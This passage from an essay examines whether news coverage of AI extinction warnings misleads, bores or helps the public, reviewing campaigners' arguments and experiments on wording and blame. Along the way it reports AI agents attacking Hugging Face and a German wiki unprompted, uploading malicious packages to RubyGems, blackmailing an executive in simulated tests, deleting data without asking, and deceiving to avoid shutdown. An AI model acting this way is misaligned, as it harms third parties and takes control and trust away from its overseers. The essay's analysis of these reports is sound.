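Early versions of the argument that AI warnings serve as marketing tended to suggest that the industry was being cynical. Richard Seymour gives a more persuasive version in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He borrows the term "criti-hype" from the scholar Lee Vinsel, who defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. People can sincerely fear a product and still make it sound more powerful than it is. The fear can even become a reason to build it, if careful people conclude that less careful people will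 otherwise build it first.

Seymour thinks the exaggeration comes from how people use the word "goal". During training, engineers adjust a language model to reduce the gap between its predictions and the correct answers, and he accepts that they may call this its goal for short. But he thinks it is a mistake to treat the shorthand as a real cause inside the machine that could produce further goals, such as staying switched on. His objection is weaker against reports of past incidents than against predictions about future systems, because agents with no inner goals could still have broken into Hugging Face.

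In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball blames journalists for assuming that the people who make the technology must know best and for not asking where the extinction story comes from. He describes a BBC *Newsnight* interview from the day after Coxon resigned. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, said that a chance of extinction above 10% was "not unreasonable", and the presenter could only reply, "Wow. Oh my god." Marcus (2026) similarly argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that Coxon could testify to what his colleagues believed, but that knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone an expert on how a war between people and machines would go.

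Marcus also claims that whenever such people "scream" about extinction, investors "toss in billions more". The timing fits, since investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues have a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT's success both attracted the money and alarmed people. Lennard, herself a critic of the industry, noted that AI shares had fallen during the days of warnings before her column. Shares fall for many reasons, but a successful sales pitch should have raised them.

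Defenders of the warnings reply that several came from people who had quit their jobs. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and Coxon and Benton left Anthropic in September. "This is not a marketing stunt," Coxon wrote in his thread, quoted in *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (Solnit, 2026). He added that executives softened their language for the press and were more afraid in private. Some people called it a publicity stunt anyway, which Solnit takes as a sign of how deeply the public distrusts the industry.

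Bode dismissed Coxon as someone who had been at Anthropic for only four months, but did not mention Coxon's longer time at OpenAI. Marcus, who thinks Coxon exaggerates and so has no stake in defending him, had objected to similar attacks two weeks earlier.

The resignations are good evidence against the claim that the warnings are a corporate trick. But Seymour never made that claim, and the resignations barely weaken Seymour's argument, because someone who leaves a company on principle can still give the public an inflated idea of what it makes.

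A stronger reply is that investigators documented the summer's incidents and companies did not always volunteer them. The Nation reports that OpenAI acknowledged an attack by its agents on a German wiki only after Reuters broke the story. Outside researchers also found that OpenAI's agents had uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a code library that programmers around the world rely on. OpenAI confirmed that its agents were involved but insisted that their actions were "benign", a word that a company would be unlikely to choose if it were trying to sell its software by making it sound dangerous.

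The incidents offer much less support for forecasts of extinction. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, wrote that the attack "feels like" more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She knows the case better than almost anyone, but this is still an impression. The marketing charge therefore does not explain the incident reports, but whether the forecasts exaggerate remains open.

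Even an exaggerated forecast may be poor advertising. Current Affairs took the warnings at face value and responded with the headline *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*.

### A true warning that sounds like all the others

The astronomer Martin Rees thinks that some catastrophic risks are real and deserve more study. In *Denial of Catastrophic Risks* (2013), published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, he wrote that sensational science stories and disaster films had filled the media, so "it may be hard to persuade the wide public" that a real catastrophe could arrive as unexpectedly as the 2008 financial crisis. In a similar piece for the website Edge, he cited the supposed Mayan prophecy of the end of the world as another distraction and asked whether people should worry about a network of computers developing a mind of its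 own.

Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, suggested how this might work for AI in *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (Baum, 2018). Most people see technology as a tool that humans control and regard a machine uprising as fiction. They can easily reject information that conflicts with such a basic belief. Illustrating a serious argument with a picture of the Terminator can reinforce the impression that the danger is fictional. Baum wrote only that such pictures "may not help", and he had no experiment on AI coverage to draw on.

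His evidence about correcting mistakes is better. In early experiments on misinformation, people read a story about a fire caused by volatile chemicals and then learned that there had been no chemicals. They accepted the correction but still gave the chemicals as the cause when they retold the story. A speaker who tells an audience to forget about angry robots may run into the same problem.

Two years later, the AI researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger treated poor public discussion as a danger in its own right. Most of *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) is about technical research that might help to prevent human extinction. But it also lists social conditions that would make a disaster more likely, such as a race between developers who cut corners on safety. One of these conditions is that people and institutions fail to assess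 and deal with the risk together because they find it so hard to talk about. Critch and Krueger describe four ways in which that could happen:

| Problem | How it would damage discussion |
|---|---|
| Alarmism | Too many concerns turn out to be unreasonable, and people stop listening, as in the story of the boy who cried wolf |
| Politicisation | Views on AI risk become tied to party loyalty, as views on climate change have in the United States |
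| Secrecy | Researchers stop sharing what they know because they fear that others will misuse it |
| Association with science fiction | The subject seems too entertaining to take seriously |

Critch and Krueger suggested that sensational reporting had put some academics off the subject. Climate researchers may have reacted similarly by understating their estimates of risk so as not to seem alarmist. If so, the public can hear too many lurid stories and too few frank expert opinions at the same time. Critch and Krueger offered no technical solution, but recommended checking whether AI researchers feel able to speak honestly and whether the public's view of the risk matches that of experts.

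Unlike the other three arguments, this one comes from people who take the possibility of catastrophe seriously. Rees, Critch and Krueger think AI or other new technologies might cause one, and Baum, who tried to stay neutral on the disputed questions, wrote that humanity's survival could depend on getting the subject right. They object to careless coverage because they want people to believe accurate warnings. Marcus is unusual in sharing nearly all of the critics' complaints while also wanting society to work much harder on AI safety. He fears a "boy-who-cried wolf situation" when AGI does arrive.

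Alarmism and association with science fiction are easy to confuse, but they call for different remedies. The boy who cried wolf lost his listeners because his earlier warnings were false. Rees worries that people could dismiss even a first, accurate warning because it resembles so many films. More careful forecasts would help with alarmism but do little about the association with science fiction.

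Many people will probably also remember forecasts such as Hubinger's as false alarms, even if the estimates were right. If the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years is slightly above 10%, people will very likely still be here when the ten years are over. Weather forecasters can show that it rained on about a tenth of the days they gave a 10% chance, but nobody can keep such a record for extinction.

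Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică* summarises for Romanian readers a *New York Times* essay that restated Rees's worry in September. The essay presents AI as the latest existential panic, after climate change and Covid-19, and says that the person who runs ahead shouting about what is coming looks mad. Yet the fear of AI has not faded with repetition. The Irish writer Mark O'Connell spent months listening to such warnings about a decade ago and didn't believe them. He writes in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (O'Connell, 2026) that the people who made them are no longer remotely on the fringe. Their ideas could have become more prominent without becoming more believable.

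People who dismissed Coxon's warning seldom said they had heard it too often. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* describes critics, mostly on the left, who reflexively said the industry was just trying to scare people. The writer had some sympathy for this response but thought it too easy. Marcus saw attacks that seemed to come from the right, including an unsupported claim that Coxon was a Democratic operative. Both groups rejected the warning because of who they thought was behind it. The belief that warnings of doom are marketing may therefore damage a warning's credibility as much as repetition does, even if the belief is false.

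### What would have to be true

Each argument depends on a claim about how people respond to coverage. Reading the articles closely or estimating the danger more accurately cannot show whether that claim is right.

| Argument | Factual claim it needs | Finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Misplaced responsibility | People blame a company less when they read that its AI "went rogue" | Readers blame the company just as much whichever wording they see |
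| Distraction | Extinction stories reduce the attention that the public or lawmakers give to present harms | Attention to present harms holds steady or grows because of these stories |
| Advertising | Warnings make customers or investors value AI companies more highly | Warnings leave sales and investment unchanged, or reduce them |
| Lost credibility | People take a new warning less seriously if they have already met many others, in the news or in fiction | People who have met many warnings take the next one as seriously as people who have met few |

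Only the argument about responsibility is mainly about understanding. The distraction argument is about salience, and the argument about lost credibility is about belief and concern. The advertising argument is about a different belief, that AI is very powerful, which someone could hold without being worried.

The claims also partly conflict. A story can't absorb and bore the same person at once, although it might absorb them at first and bore them months later. A warning also can't impress people with AI's power if they have stopped believing it. But investors may react differently from the general public, so a warning that no longer frightens voters could still attract investment.

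## The case for repeating the warning

People who want to repeat the warning disagree with the critics mainly about how much the public has already heard. Campaigners find that many ordinary people know the claim that AI could cause human extinction mostly from films, and that many officials have never discussed it, even though it seems to be everywhere to anyone who follows the news closely. Campaigners also think that silence and mild wording mislead the public more than alarm does, because both hide how worried many experts are.

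### Who has heard the argument?

*Recap of my last month of AI street interviews* (2026) describes an activist's conversations with people along the way from Chicago to Berkeley in the summer of 2026. Almost none of them knew what recent AI systems could do. When asked whether AI might go rogue and kill everyone, they tended to say, without much emotion, that it sounded possible. The idea of a comfortable future in which nobody needed them upset them far more. These are one traveller's impressions, but a research firm found a similar lack of awareness. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups the firm held in July and August to test messages about AI risk. Most participants had not heard of the attack on Hugging Face, and many were horrified to learn of it.

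In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (July 2026), the head of CeSIA, a French think tank, makes a similar claim about people in power. He estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. Of those he has met at international forums, he thinks at least a third did not even know serious people were worried. CeSIA's work includes holding such conversations, so he has an interest in saying the world needs more of them. He admits this and tells readers to "discount accordingly".

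He also cites CeSIA's search of the 1,534 written submissions to the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI governance, which found "cyber" in 518 of them, "superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people) in 15, and "takeover" in one. A reader objected that many submissions discussed the danger in other words, and used an AI model to check them all. The reader found that 108, or 7%, raised loss of control or something similar. The African Union, for instance, had warned that AI might use deception to avoid being shut down. CeSIA's head accepted that his search for "takeover" had been too narrow, but replied that losing control of AI is not the same as extinction, and that only about nine submissions described the danger in existential terms.

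Even 7% is low for a consultation about governing AI, though it is more than a hundred times the figure he first stressed. The counts also can't show why the other organisations left the subject out. Some may never have heard the argument, while others may have rejected it or thought it unwise to mention. All of this evidence predates the September 2026 coverage, after which it became harder to say that people had heard nothing.

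### Saying it plainly

CeSIA's head describes one case in which the silence was deliberate. About ten civil society groups, most of which had signed a public call for limits on AI, drafted a joint letter to an international consultation. The draft named no specific risk because the drafters feared that officials would dismiss the whole letter if they disagreed about one risk. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent its own letter. Every sentence in the joint letter may have been true, but an official reading it could reasonably have concluded that none of these groups was worried about a catastrophe.

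The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, has rejected this sort of caution more firmly than most. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI wrote that it wanted to "shatter" the Overton window, the range of opinions people can hold without seeming extreme. It argued that plenty of other groups were already being diplomatic and that audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them. MIRI wants governments to halt development of the most advanced AI worldwide, and thinks nobody will agree to that without knowing the full reason. It accepted that some officials might stop inviting it to meetings as a result.

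Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the danger, wrote a book for general readers warning about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, according to MIRI (2025). Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* asks whether the world needs another basic case for why AI could be dangerous, and answers "definitely yes", because people who read constantly have no idea how little information reaches everyone else.

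Some advisers had suggested that campaigners talk about job losses, bioterrorism or the water that data centres use instead. Soares, in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, gives four reasons for refusing:

- People notice when a speaker's stated worry is not the real one, and then trust the speaker less.
- Blunt conversations with elected officials have gone better than attempts to change the subject.
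- Measures against deepfakes or bioterrorism would not stop anyone from building superintelligence.
- There may not be enough time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to this one.

Soares's evidence for the second reason is mostly private conversations, which outsiders can't check. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he also cites responses to advance copies of the book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. Soares acknowledges that most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. Those who endorsed the book did not necessarily agree with all of it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who gave the qualified statement, wrote that he was sceptical that AI's current path would lead to extinction.

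Soares also describes a dispute that shows how hard his advice is to test. He had urged the drafters of SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks, to say explicitly that AI threatened humanity with extinction. After Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, one drafter concluded that a slightly milder version might have passed. Soares concluded that the bill had been too mild to be credible, since people who expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask companies for annual reports. He admits that the veto is consistent with both views.

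PauseAI, a group campaigning to pause the development of the most powerful AI systems, publishes rules for its volunteers. The table lists six from PauseAI's *Communication Strategy*.

| Rule | PauseAI's reason |
|---|---|
| Defer to experts | The scenario is so extreme that people's first instinct is to dismiss it |
| Use simple language | Jargon bores listeners, and many of them are not native English speakers |
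| Show emotion | Seeing someone else's fear or anger gives people permission to feel their own |
| Emphasise uncertainty | Nobody can predict the future, and a significant chance of disaster is reason enough to act |
| Inspire hope | People who feel only dread do nothing |
| Don't soften the message for tactical reasons | If every group did so, nobody would be telling the truth |

People who warn plainly about AI don't all say the same thing. PauseAI tells volunteers never to say that AI *will* take over, while Yudkowsky and Soares put "Everyone Dies" on the cover of their book. PauseAI also wants people to know that AI models are "digital brains", a phrase close to the imagery that critics of AI coverage dislike.

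Deferring to experts may work less well than PauseAI hopes. The script used in the July focus groups cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry. Engagious reports that liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The result might have been different if the script had cited independent scientists, as PauseAI recommends, instead of the heads of AI companies.

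### How repetition could help

The simplest argument for repetition is that an unfamiliar idea sounds less absurd the second or third time. CeSIA's head complains that funders "treat repetition as redundancy", so groups struggle to get money to deliver a message that others are already delivering. By one estimate he cites, American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He argues that researchers get credit for novelty, but officials need to hear the same thing from several independent people. He often ignores a problem himself until a second, independent source raises it.

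He cites work by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who found that ten-minute doorstep conversations changed attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, or two points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25. He concludes that a single half-hour meeting with a minister's busy chief of staff will achieve almost nothing.

That is a good argument against relying on one meeting, but it doesn't follow that ten meetings would achieve ten times as much. He also cites McCombs and Shaw as evidence that an issue must appear repeatedly before people treat it as a priority, although they did not test how many appearances an issue needs. Finally, he cites advertising research, including the 1972 article "Why Three Exposures May Be Enough". If three are enough, officials who have heard nothing should hear the argument several times, but newspaper readers on their thirtieth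 story may gain little from another. Experiments by Lecheler and colleagues tested repetition more directly, with mixed results.

Repetition might also make it more acceptable to worry in public. Soares thinks listeners copy a speaker's attitude, so someone who sounds embarrassed when talking about extinction teaches them that the subject is embarrassing. PauseAI's rule about showing emotion relies on the same idea, and MIRI has asked its supporters to "normalize" the subject by discussing it with friends and family.

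The response to Jacob Coxon's resignation seems to support this. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that more senior people had said much the same for years. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", though Soares had quoted him as saying that regulation would put the United States behind China. Perhaps years of warnings had made it safe for a politician to say so. But the audience for such warnings had not grown steadily. A similar resignation post by Jan Leike of OpenAI in May 2024 got 6.1 million views, while one by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million in its first 48 hours. Lichtenberg thinks that growing anger about data centres had prepared the public for Coxon's warning.

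He also suggests a less flattering explanation, which Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade". People find a claim more plausible the more they hear it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. This can happen as easily with a false claim as with a true one. Making it socially acceptable to worry about AI is therefore valuable only if the worry is justified, which can't be judged from the size of the audience.

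The third benefit, readiness, matters most after a disaster. Some people in AI safety expect a "warning shot", a smaller accident that will persuade everyone of the larger danger. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch, argues in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that such an accident will persuade people only if they already know what it would mean, can recognise it quickly and see what to do next. She imagines an AI system that kills thousands of intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, and by the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest.

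Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about Covid-19 in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of their book's online supplement. The pandemic made the danger of viruses obvious, yet governments did not ban the riskiest laboratory research. *Warning shots* (2026) is more hopeful that deliberate public statements can move politicians to act without a disaster, once they realise that the first serious AI accident could kill everyone. Some campaigners have also complained that AI companies explain incidents mainly for regulators and business partners, which leaves the public unprepared for the next one.

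The August focus groups are the closest thing to a test of readiness. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack and reported a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the attack and needed it explained. But the explanation came after the event, which suggests that people may need less preparation than Elmore thinks. The firm published no figures for the effect, and it changed other parts of the script at the same time, so the account of the attack may not explain the whole effect.

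### Heard often is not understood

Most advocates of repeating the warning would say they want to repeat the reasons as well as the conclusion. They would agree that a person can hear a hundred times that AI might kill everyone and still be unable to say why. MIRI plans to use television interviews and social media posts to lead people to books and websites that explain the argument properly, and later posts to remind them of it. Soares also gives talks, including one at Harvard in March 2026. Elmore recommends teaching a general view of the danger, because people mistake a detailed scenario for a prediction and then fail to recognise the danger in any other form.

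But the version of a warning that spreads furthest may explain the least. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes how Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, covered Anthropic's blackmail experiment. The video did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in the company's paper. It then got 10 million views. People who hear a warning also may not agree with it. Hank Green, whose science channel ran a video sponsored by the campaign group ControlAI, said afterwards that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us.

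Yudkowsky and Soares have themselves described how early warnings can do damage. They call it the Lemoine effect, after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for saying that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. In *The Lemoine Effect*, they argue that the most easily alarmed person always raises the alarm about AI too soon. Others rightly dismiss it, and keep dismissing such alarms after the technology has improved. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the world shouldn't wait for a clearer sign, but the effect is also a reason to be careful about which warnings to repeat.

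Much of this case is also about meetings, books and conversations rather than news coverage. CeSIA's head says that his essay is about persuading policymakers and that public pressure is a separate route. Someone could accept everything he says about the UN and still think newspapers should run fewer stories about extinction.

Several findings would count against the advocates. If surveys showed that most people could already explain the argument, repeating it would be less necessary. If people who heard a good explanation five times understood it no better than people who heard it once, familiarity would not be helping. Plain speaking would look like a mistake if listeners trusted a blunt speaker less than a cautious one. If countries that had campaigned for years responded to a serious AI accident no better than other countries, the campaigns would not have made them better prepared.

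*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of American registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. This is awkward for advocates of repeating the warning, because those 27% already think the danger is real. Advocates can reply that repetition is how an issue becomes a priority, but unless they say how much repetition should be enough, no failure could count as evidence against them. CeSIA's head does give a number, predicting half in jest that he will have to repeat his own essay two to four times.

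## Does human-like language change what readers believe?

In the most direct test so far, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) found that human-like wording made little or no immediate difference to readers' opinions. Articles about the dangers of AI did change some of those opinions in a single sitting. Critics of phrases such as "going rogue" assume that people judge an AI system differently when a text describes it as if it were a person, but until recently few researchers had tested this.

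### The same articles in two wordings

The researchers recruited 900 Americans without a background in computer science through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They kept the answers of the 815 who got at least seven of nine reading comprehension questions right. Each participant answered questions about AI, read a packet of seven or eight pages, and then answered more questions. The task took 38 minutes on average.

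Four of the five packets explained how a technology works. Two were about large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and two were about recommendation systems, which choose the films or products that a website suggests. The researchers picked neutral articles about AI and wrote two versions of each. One version used verbs associated with people and described AI as acting by itself, while the other used more technical verbs and described AI as a tool that people use.

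| Subject | Human-like wording | Plain wording |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | "nobody fully understands how they think and make the decisions they do" | "nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them" |
| Recommendation systems | "smart engines" that make predictions | "complex sets of algorithms" that companies use to make predictions |

The researchers included a fifth packet, "Doomsday", to check whether a single reading could change anyone's opinions at all. Its 97 readers saw excerpts from a report on catastrophic AI risks, a *New York Times* article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of another simulated blackmail test, this time with an executive as the target.

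The questions covered loss of human control, the replacement of human workers, the value of safety testing, AI's overall effect on society, and responsibility for harm. For the responsibility questions, participants read short scenarios, such as one in which a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours, and ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most to least responsible.

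Hou and colleagues report their results as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the probability of the observed results under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. A Bayes factor of 7 for "no effect" means the results are seven times as probable if the wording makes no difference as they are if it makes some difference. The study treated factors below 3 as inconclusive, those above 3 as moderate evidence and those above 10 as strong evidence. Unlike a conventional significance test, this method can provide evidence that there is no effect, rather than only failing to find one.

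### What changed readers' opinions

When the researchers combined the packets on both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes. It was inconclusive on the other, whether AI would become as good as human teachers. The table gives the outcomes that matter most for coverage of AI threats.

| Outcome | Human-like or plain wording | Before and after the dangers packet |
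|---|---|---|
| Responsibility of users | No effect (6.67) | No change (4.83) |
| Responsibility of developers | No effect (6.36) | No change (3.27) |
| Responsibility of the AI system | No effect (7.32) | Inconclusive (2.21 for no change) |
| Humans losing control | No effect (7.14) | Inconclusive (1.47 for no change) |
| Confidence in safety testing | No effect (7.96) | Change (36.87) |
| AI's effect on society | No effect (8.21) | Change (147,324) |

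The plain version did not lead readers to hold developers more responsible in the scenarios that followed, even though it often described people, rather than AI systems, as the ones acting. In the plain packet on recommendation systems, for example, readers learned that companies use these systems to influence what people buy, while in the other version the systems did the influencing themselves. Critics of "rogue AI" want journalists to make a similar change.

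However, the combined figures make the evidence look more uniform than it is. For language models alone, which are much closer to what people mean by rogue AI, the evidence favoured no effect on only seven of the 13 outcomes. The results for loss of control and the AI system's responsibility were inconclusive.

The findings also depend on the effect size the researchers assumed. Their main analysis treated half a point on a five-point scale as a small but meaningful effect. When they repeated it assuming effects half that size, the evidence still clearly favoured no effect for only two of the 13 outcomes for language models. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence against a moderate immediate effect, but it can't rule out a small one.

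A Bayes factor of 147,324 is very strong evidence that opinion changed, but it doesn't measure the size of the change. After reading the dangers packet, people rated AI's effect on society 0.40 points lower on average on a five-point scale, and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32. Both changes are smaller than the half-point yardstick. But readers of the other four packets became slightly more positive on both questions, so the articles about danger did make a difference.

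People who read about blackmail and catastrophe did not clearly become more worried about losing control of AI, but this may be because the questions changed. To avoid repetition, the researchers asked different questions before and after the reading, and the later ones described more extreme possibilities, such as humans being unable to turn AI systems off. Agreement fell in every group, but by only 0.14 points among readers of the dangers packet, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 points among the others. The packet may have made people more worried even though agreement fell, because the later questions were harder to agree with. The researchers compared these readers only with their own earlier answers, so they did not test this.

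The scenarios about responsibility have a different weakness, which is that none involves an AI system acting against its operators' wishes. Someone who had just read about an AI system blackmailing an executive might apply the lesson to a case like that. Most of the scenarios involve everyday mistakes, and often a careless user, such as a teacher who doesn't notice errors in AI-generated course material.

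Hou and colleagues also tested whether readers would start to use human-like language themselves. Participants described one picture of a conversation between a person and a chatbot before the reading and a different one after it, and an AI model counted the human-like phrases. The count rose among readers of the dangers packet. The Bayes factor for this result is 2.671, which is inconclusive by the researchers' own thresholds, although they call it strong evidence. The appendix tables do not include the writing task, and the change of picture could also have affected the count. The result does little to support the plausible idea that frightening articles teach people to talk about AI as a person.

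### A smaller study that found less blame for the company

Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, reached a conclusion much closer to the critics' view. Students at the University of South Carolina read about "Dr. A.I.", a fictional language model that recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people went to hospital and one died. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the other, the text described Dr. A.I. as something a company had created, and the recommendation "was generated by" the model. The students then rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients on separate scales from 1 to 100.

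Petersen and Almor's text was closer to a news story than the packets were, because they varied the wording in the account of the harm itself. They concluded that readers held the company less responsible when the text described the AI as an agent. They also found that this wording led students to hold the AI itself more responsible, but only students with less experience with AI.

The students' average ratings don't show the difference in the company's responsibility. Those who read about an agent gave the company 72 on average, and those who read about a tool gave it 69, a small difference in the opposite direction. The researchers based their conclusion on a statistical model that also accounted for each student's experience with AI. They preferred the model because the ratings were too lopsided for averages to be informative. That is a fair reason, but medians are less distorted by lopsided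 data, and they were also nearly equal, at 72 and 71.

The sample was small, with 122 students after exclusions. If wording had no effect, chance alone would produce a result as strong as the main ones about one time in 30, and the researchers tested several relationships, which makes a chance finding more likely. The study justifies a larger experiment on reports of harm, but its evidence is too weak to outweigh the null result from Hou and colleagues.

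Even if Petersen and Almor are right, students who read either version still gave the company the highest average blame rating of the three, well above the AI's 49. Because the scales were separate, a student could blame the AI more without blaming the company less. But both versions mentioned that families were preparing to sue the company, which would have reminded readers of its responsibility. A news report about a rogue AI may not include such a reminder.

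### Machine-like words can build trust too

Critics also worry that human-like wording makes people trust AI too much. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports two German experiments on trust. In the first, 862 people read a news-style article about a chatbot that had given better answers to patients' questions than doctors had. Some versions stressed progress and others stressed risk. The article also described the chatbot in human-like terms, such as warmth and empathy, in machine-like terms, such as precision and objectivity, or used neither kind of term.

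The researchers measured trust on a seven-point scale. For a reader with average knowledge and experience of AI, their estimates add up to the following differences in trust, compared with the version that stressed risk and used neither kind of description.

| Description of the chatbot | Article stressing risk | Article stressing progress |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 (baseline) | +0.43 |
| Human-like | +0.28 | +0.31 |
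| Machine-like | +0.48 | +0.43 |

Machine-like wording raised trust more reliably than human-like wording. The effect of human-like wording was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Whether the article presented AI as a risk or as progress made a clear difference only when it used neither kind of wording. An editor who replaced "caring" with "precise" to avoid humanising a chatbot might therefore leave readers trusting it at least as much.

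In the second experiment, 868 people read an article about AI and then talked to a chatbot, either "Kai", which had a human picture and a warm manner, or "InfoBot", which had a picture of a chip. People felt a stronger personal connection to Kai but did not trust it more. Whether the article stressed risk or progress had no direct effect on what they thought of the chatbot, but it had a very small indirect effect through fear.

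These experiments have limited relevance to stories about rogue AI. All the descriptions were flattering, and calling a chatbot empathetic is very different from saying that it escaped. Neither experiment measured blame. Many participants may also have paid little attention. Silva Luna and colleagues had planned to exclude anyone who gave identical answers throughout more than one block of questions, but relaxed the rule because it would have removed about three quarters of respondents.

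### Telling readers that AI is risky or beneficial

Experiments that change what a text says about AI have produced clearer results than those that change its verbs. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, a survey experiment with a nationally representative sample, people who read about AI as social progress supported it more than people who read about it as a Pandora's box. Some participants also saw pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing AIs from films, and the pictures made no difference to their opinions. This is somewhat reassuring for people who dislike the Terminator illustrations in AI news, but they worry that such pictures make a real danger look fictional, and the experiment measured support for AI instead.

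Framing can also affect what people want governments to do. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025), Brodeur, Cook and Valenta presented AI's environmental effects as positive or negative to 2,142 Americans. Positive messages made people more optimistic about those effects and less supportive of regulation. Hou and colleagues cite *Framing affects support for the development of artificial intelligence in the United States* (2025), by Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, as evidence that stressing risk can change people's views of AI, and give this as a reason for testing articles that warn explicitly of danger.

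The dangers packet is hard to compare with earlier work because most studies of public opinion have asked about AI in general or about particular uses. Biały and colleagues found that artificial general intelligence was almost absent from the empirical research they reviewed.

The experiments on wording also did not test whether human-like language gives readers a less accurate idea of why an AI system caused harm, though many critics say correct understanding is what they care about. Hou and colleagues asked comprehension questions, but to exclude inattentive readers, and Petersen and Almor asked students to retell the story for the same reason. A reader could blame the company just as much under either wording and still think the system acted out of spite.

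### Who gets the blame when AI acts without orders

Changing the facts of a story can greatly shift blame even when its style stays the same. In Carro and Lagnado (2026), *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, about 160 British and American participants read one of three stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts, then rated blame for the system and its user on separate scales from 0 to 100.

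| What happens in the story | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking accounts | 47 | 87 |
| The user tells the AI to make money, and it chooses hacking | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the method | 73 | 49 |

A careful report of the attack on Hugging Face would have to mention that nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack it. If readers react as people did in this experiment, that fact will make them blame the agents more, whichever verb the reporter uses and even if the headline leaves out "rogue".

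But in the hacking stories, an ordinary user benefited from the AI's independence. When Carro and Lagnado added the system's developer to the story, participants judged the developer an important cause of the harm and assigned less causal responsibility to the user, but not to the AI. In the summer's tests, the AI companies were both developer and user, so it is unclear how far these results apply to them. People might excuse OpenAI as a user whose agents disobeyed, or hold it responsible as the company that built them.

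Blaming an AI system can also have consequences for the people it harms. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had caused accidental harm. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one case. The researchers then told all the participants that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system.

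One participant originally assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. With the AI removed, this participant raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, but lowered the company's to 30%.

How common this was depends on how the AI's share of the blame should be reassigned. If the company should absorb all of it, some went to the victim or user instead in 73% of the judgements that had blamed the AI. But that figure would include any jurors who scaled up everyone else's share in proportion, without changing their mind about anyone. After Nguyen and colleagues allowed for this, blame shifted from the company to the victim or user in 27% of cases, which is a better estimate of how many people treated blame for the machine as something other than blame for the company.

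The jurors' reasons don't clearly support the theory that people blame AI because they see it as human. Participants who thought the AI systems they used every day could plan or feel were, at most, slightly more likely to assign fault to the AI in the cases. One juror thought an AI system deserved most of the fault because it had deleted business data without checking with anyone. Another gave the AI some fault but traced the deletion back to a human decision, reasoning that the AI could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it to.

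There is little evidence that human-like verbs alone lead readers to excuse a company. It is more plausible that readers do so when a story leaves out what the company did, such as failing to isolate a test from the internet. A reporter can explain or omit that failure whether or not the story says the agents "escaped."

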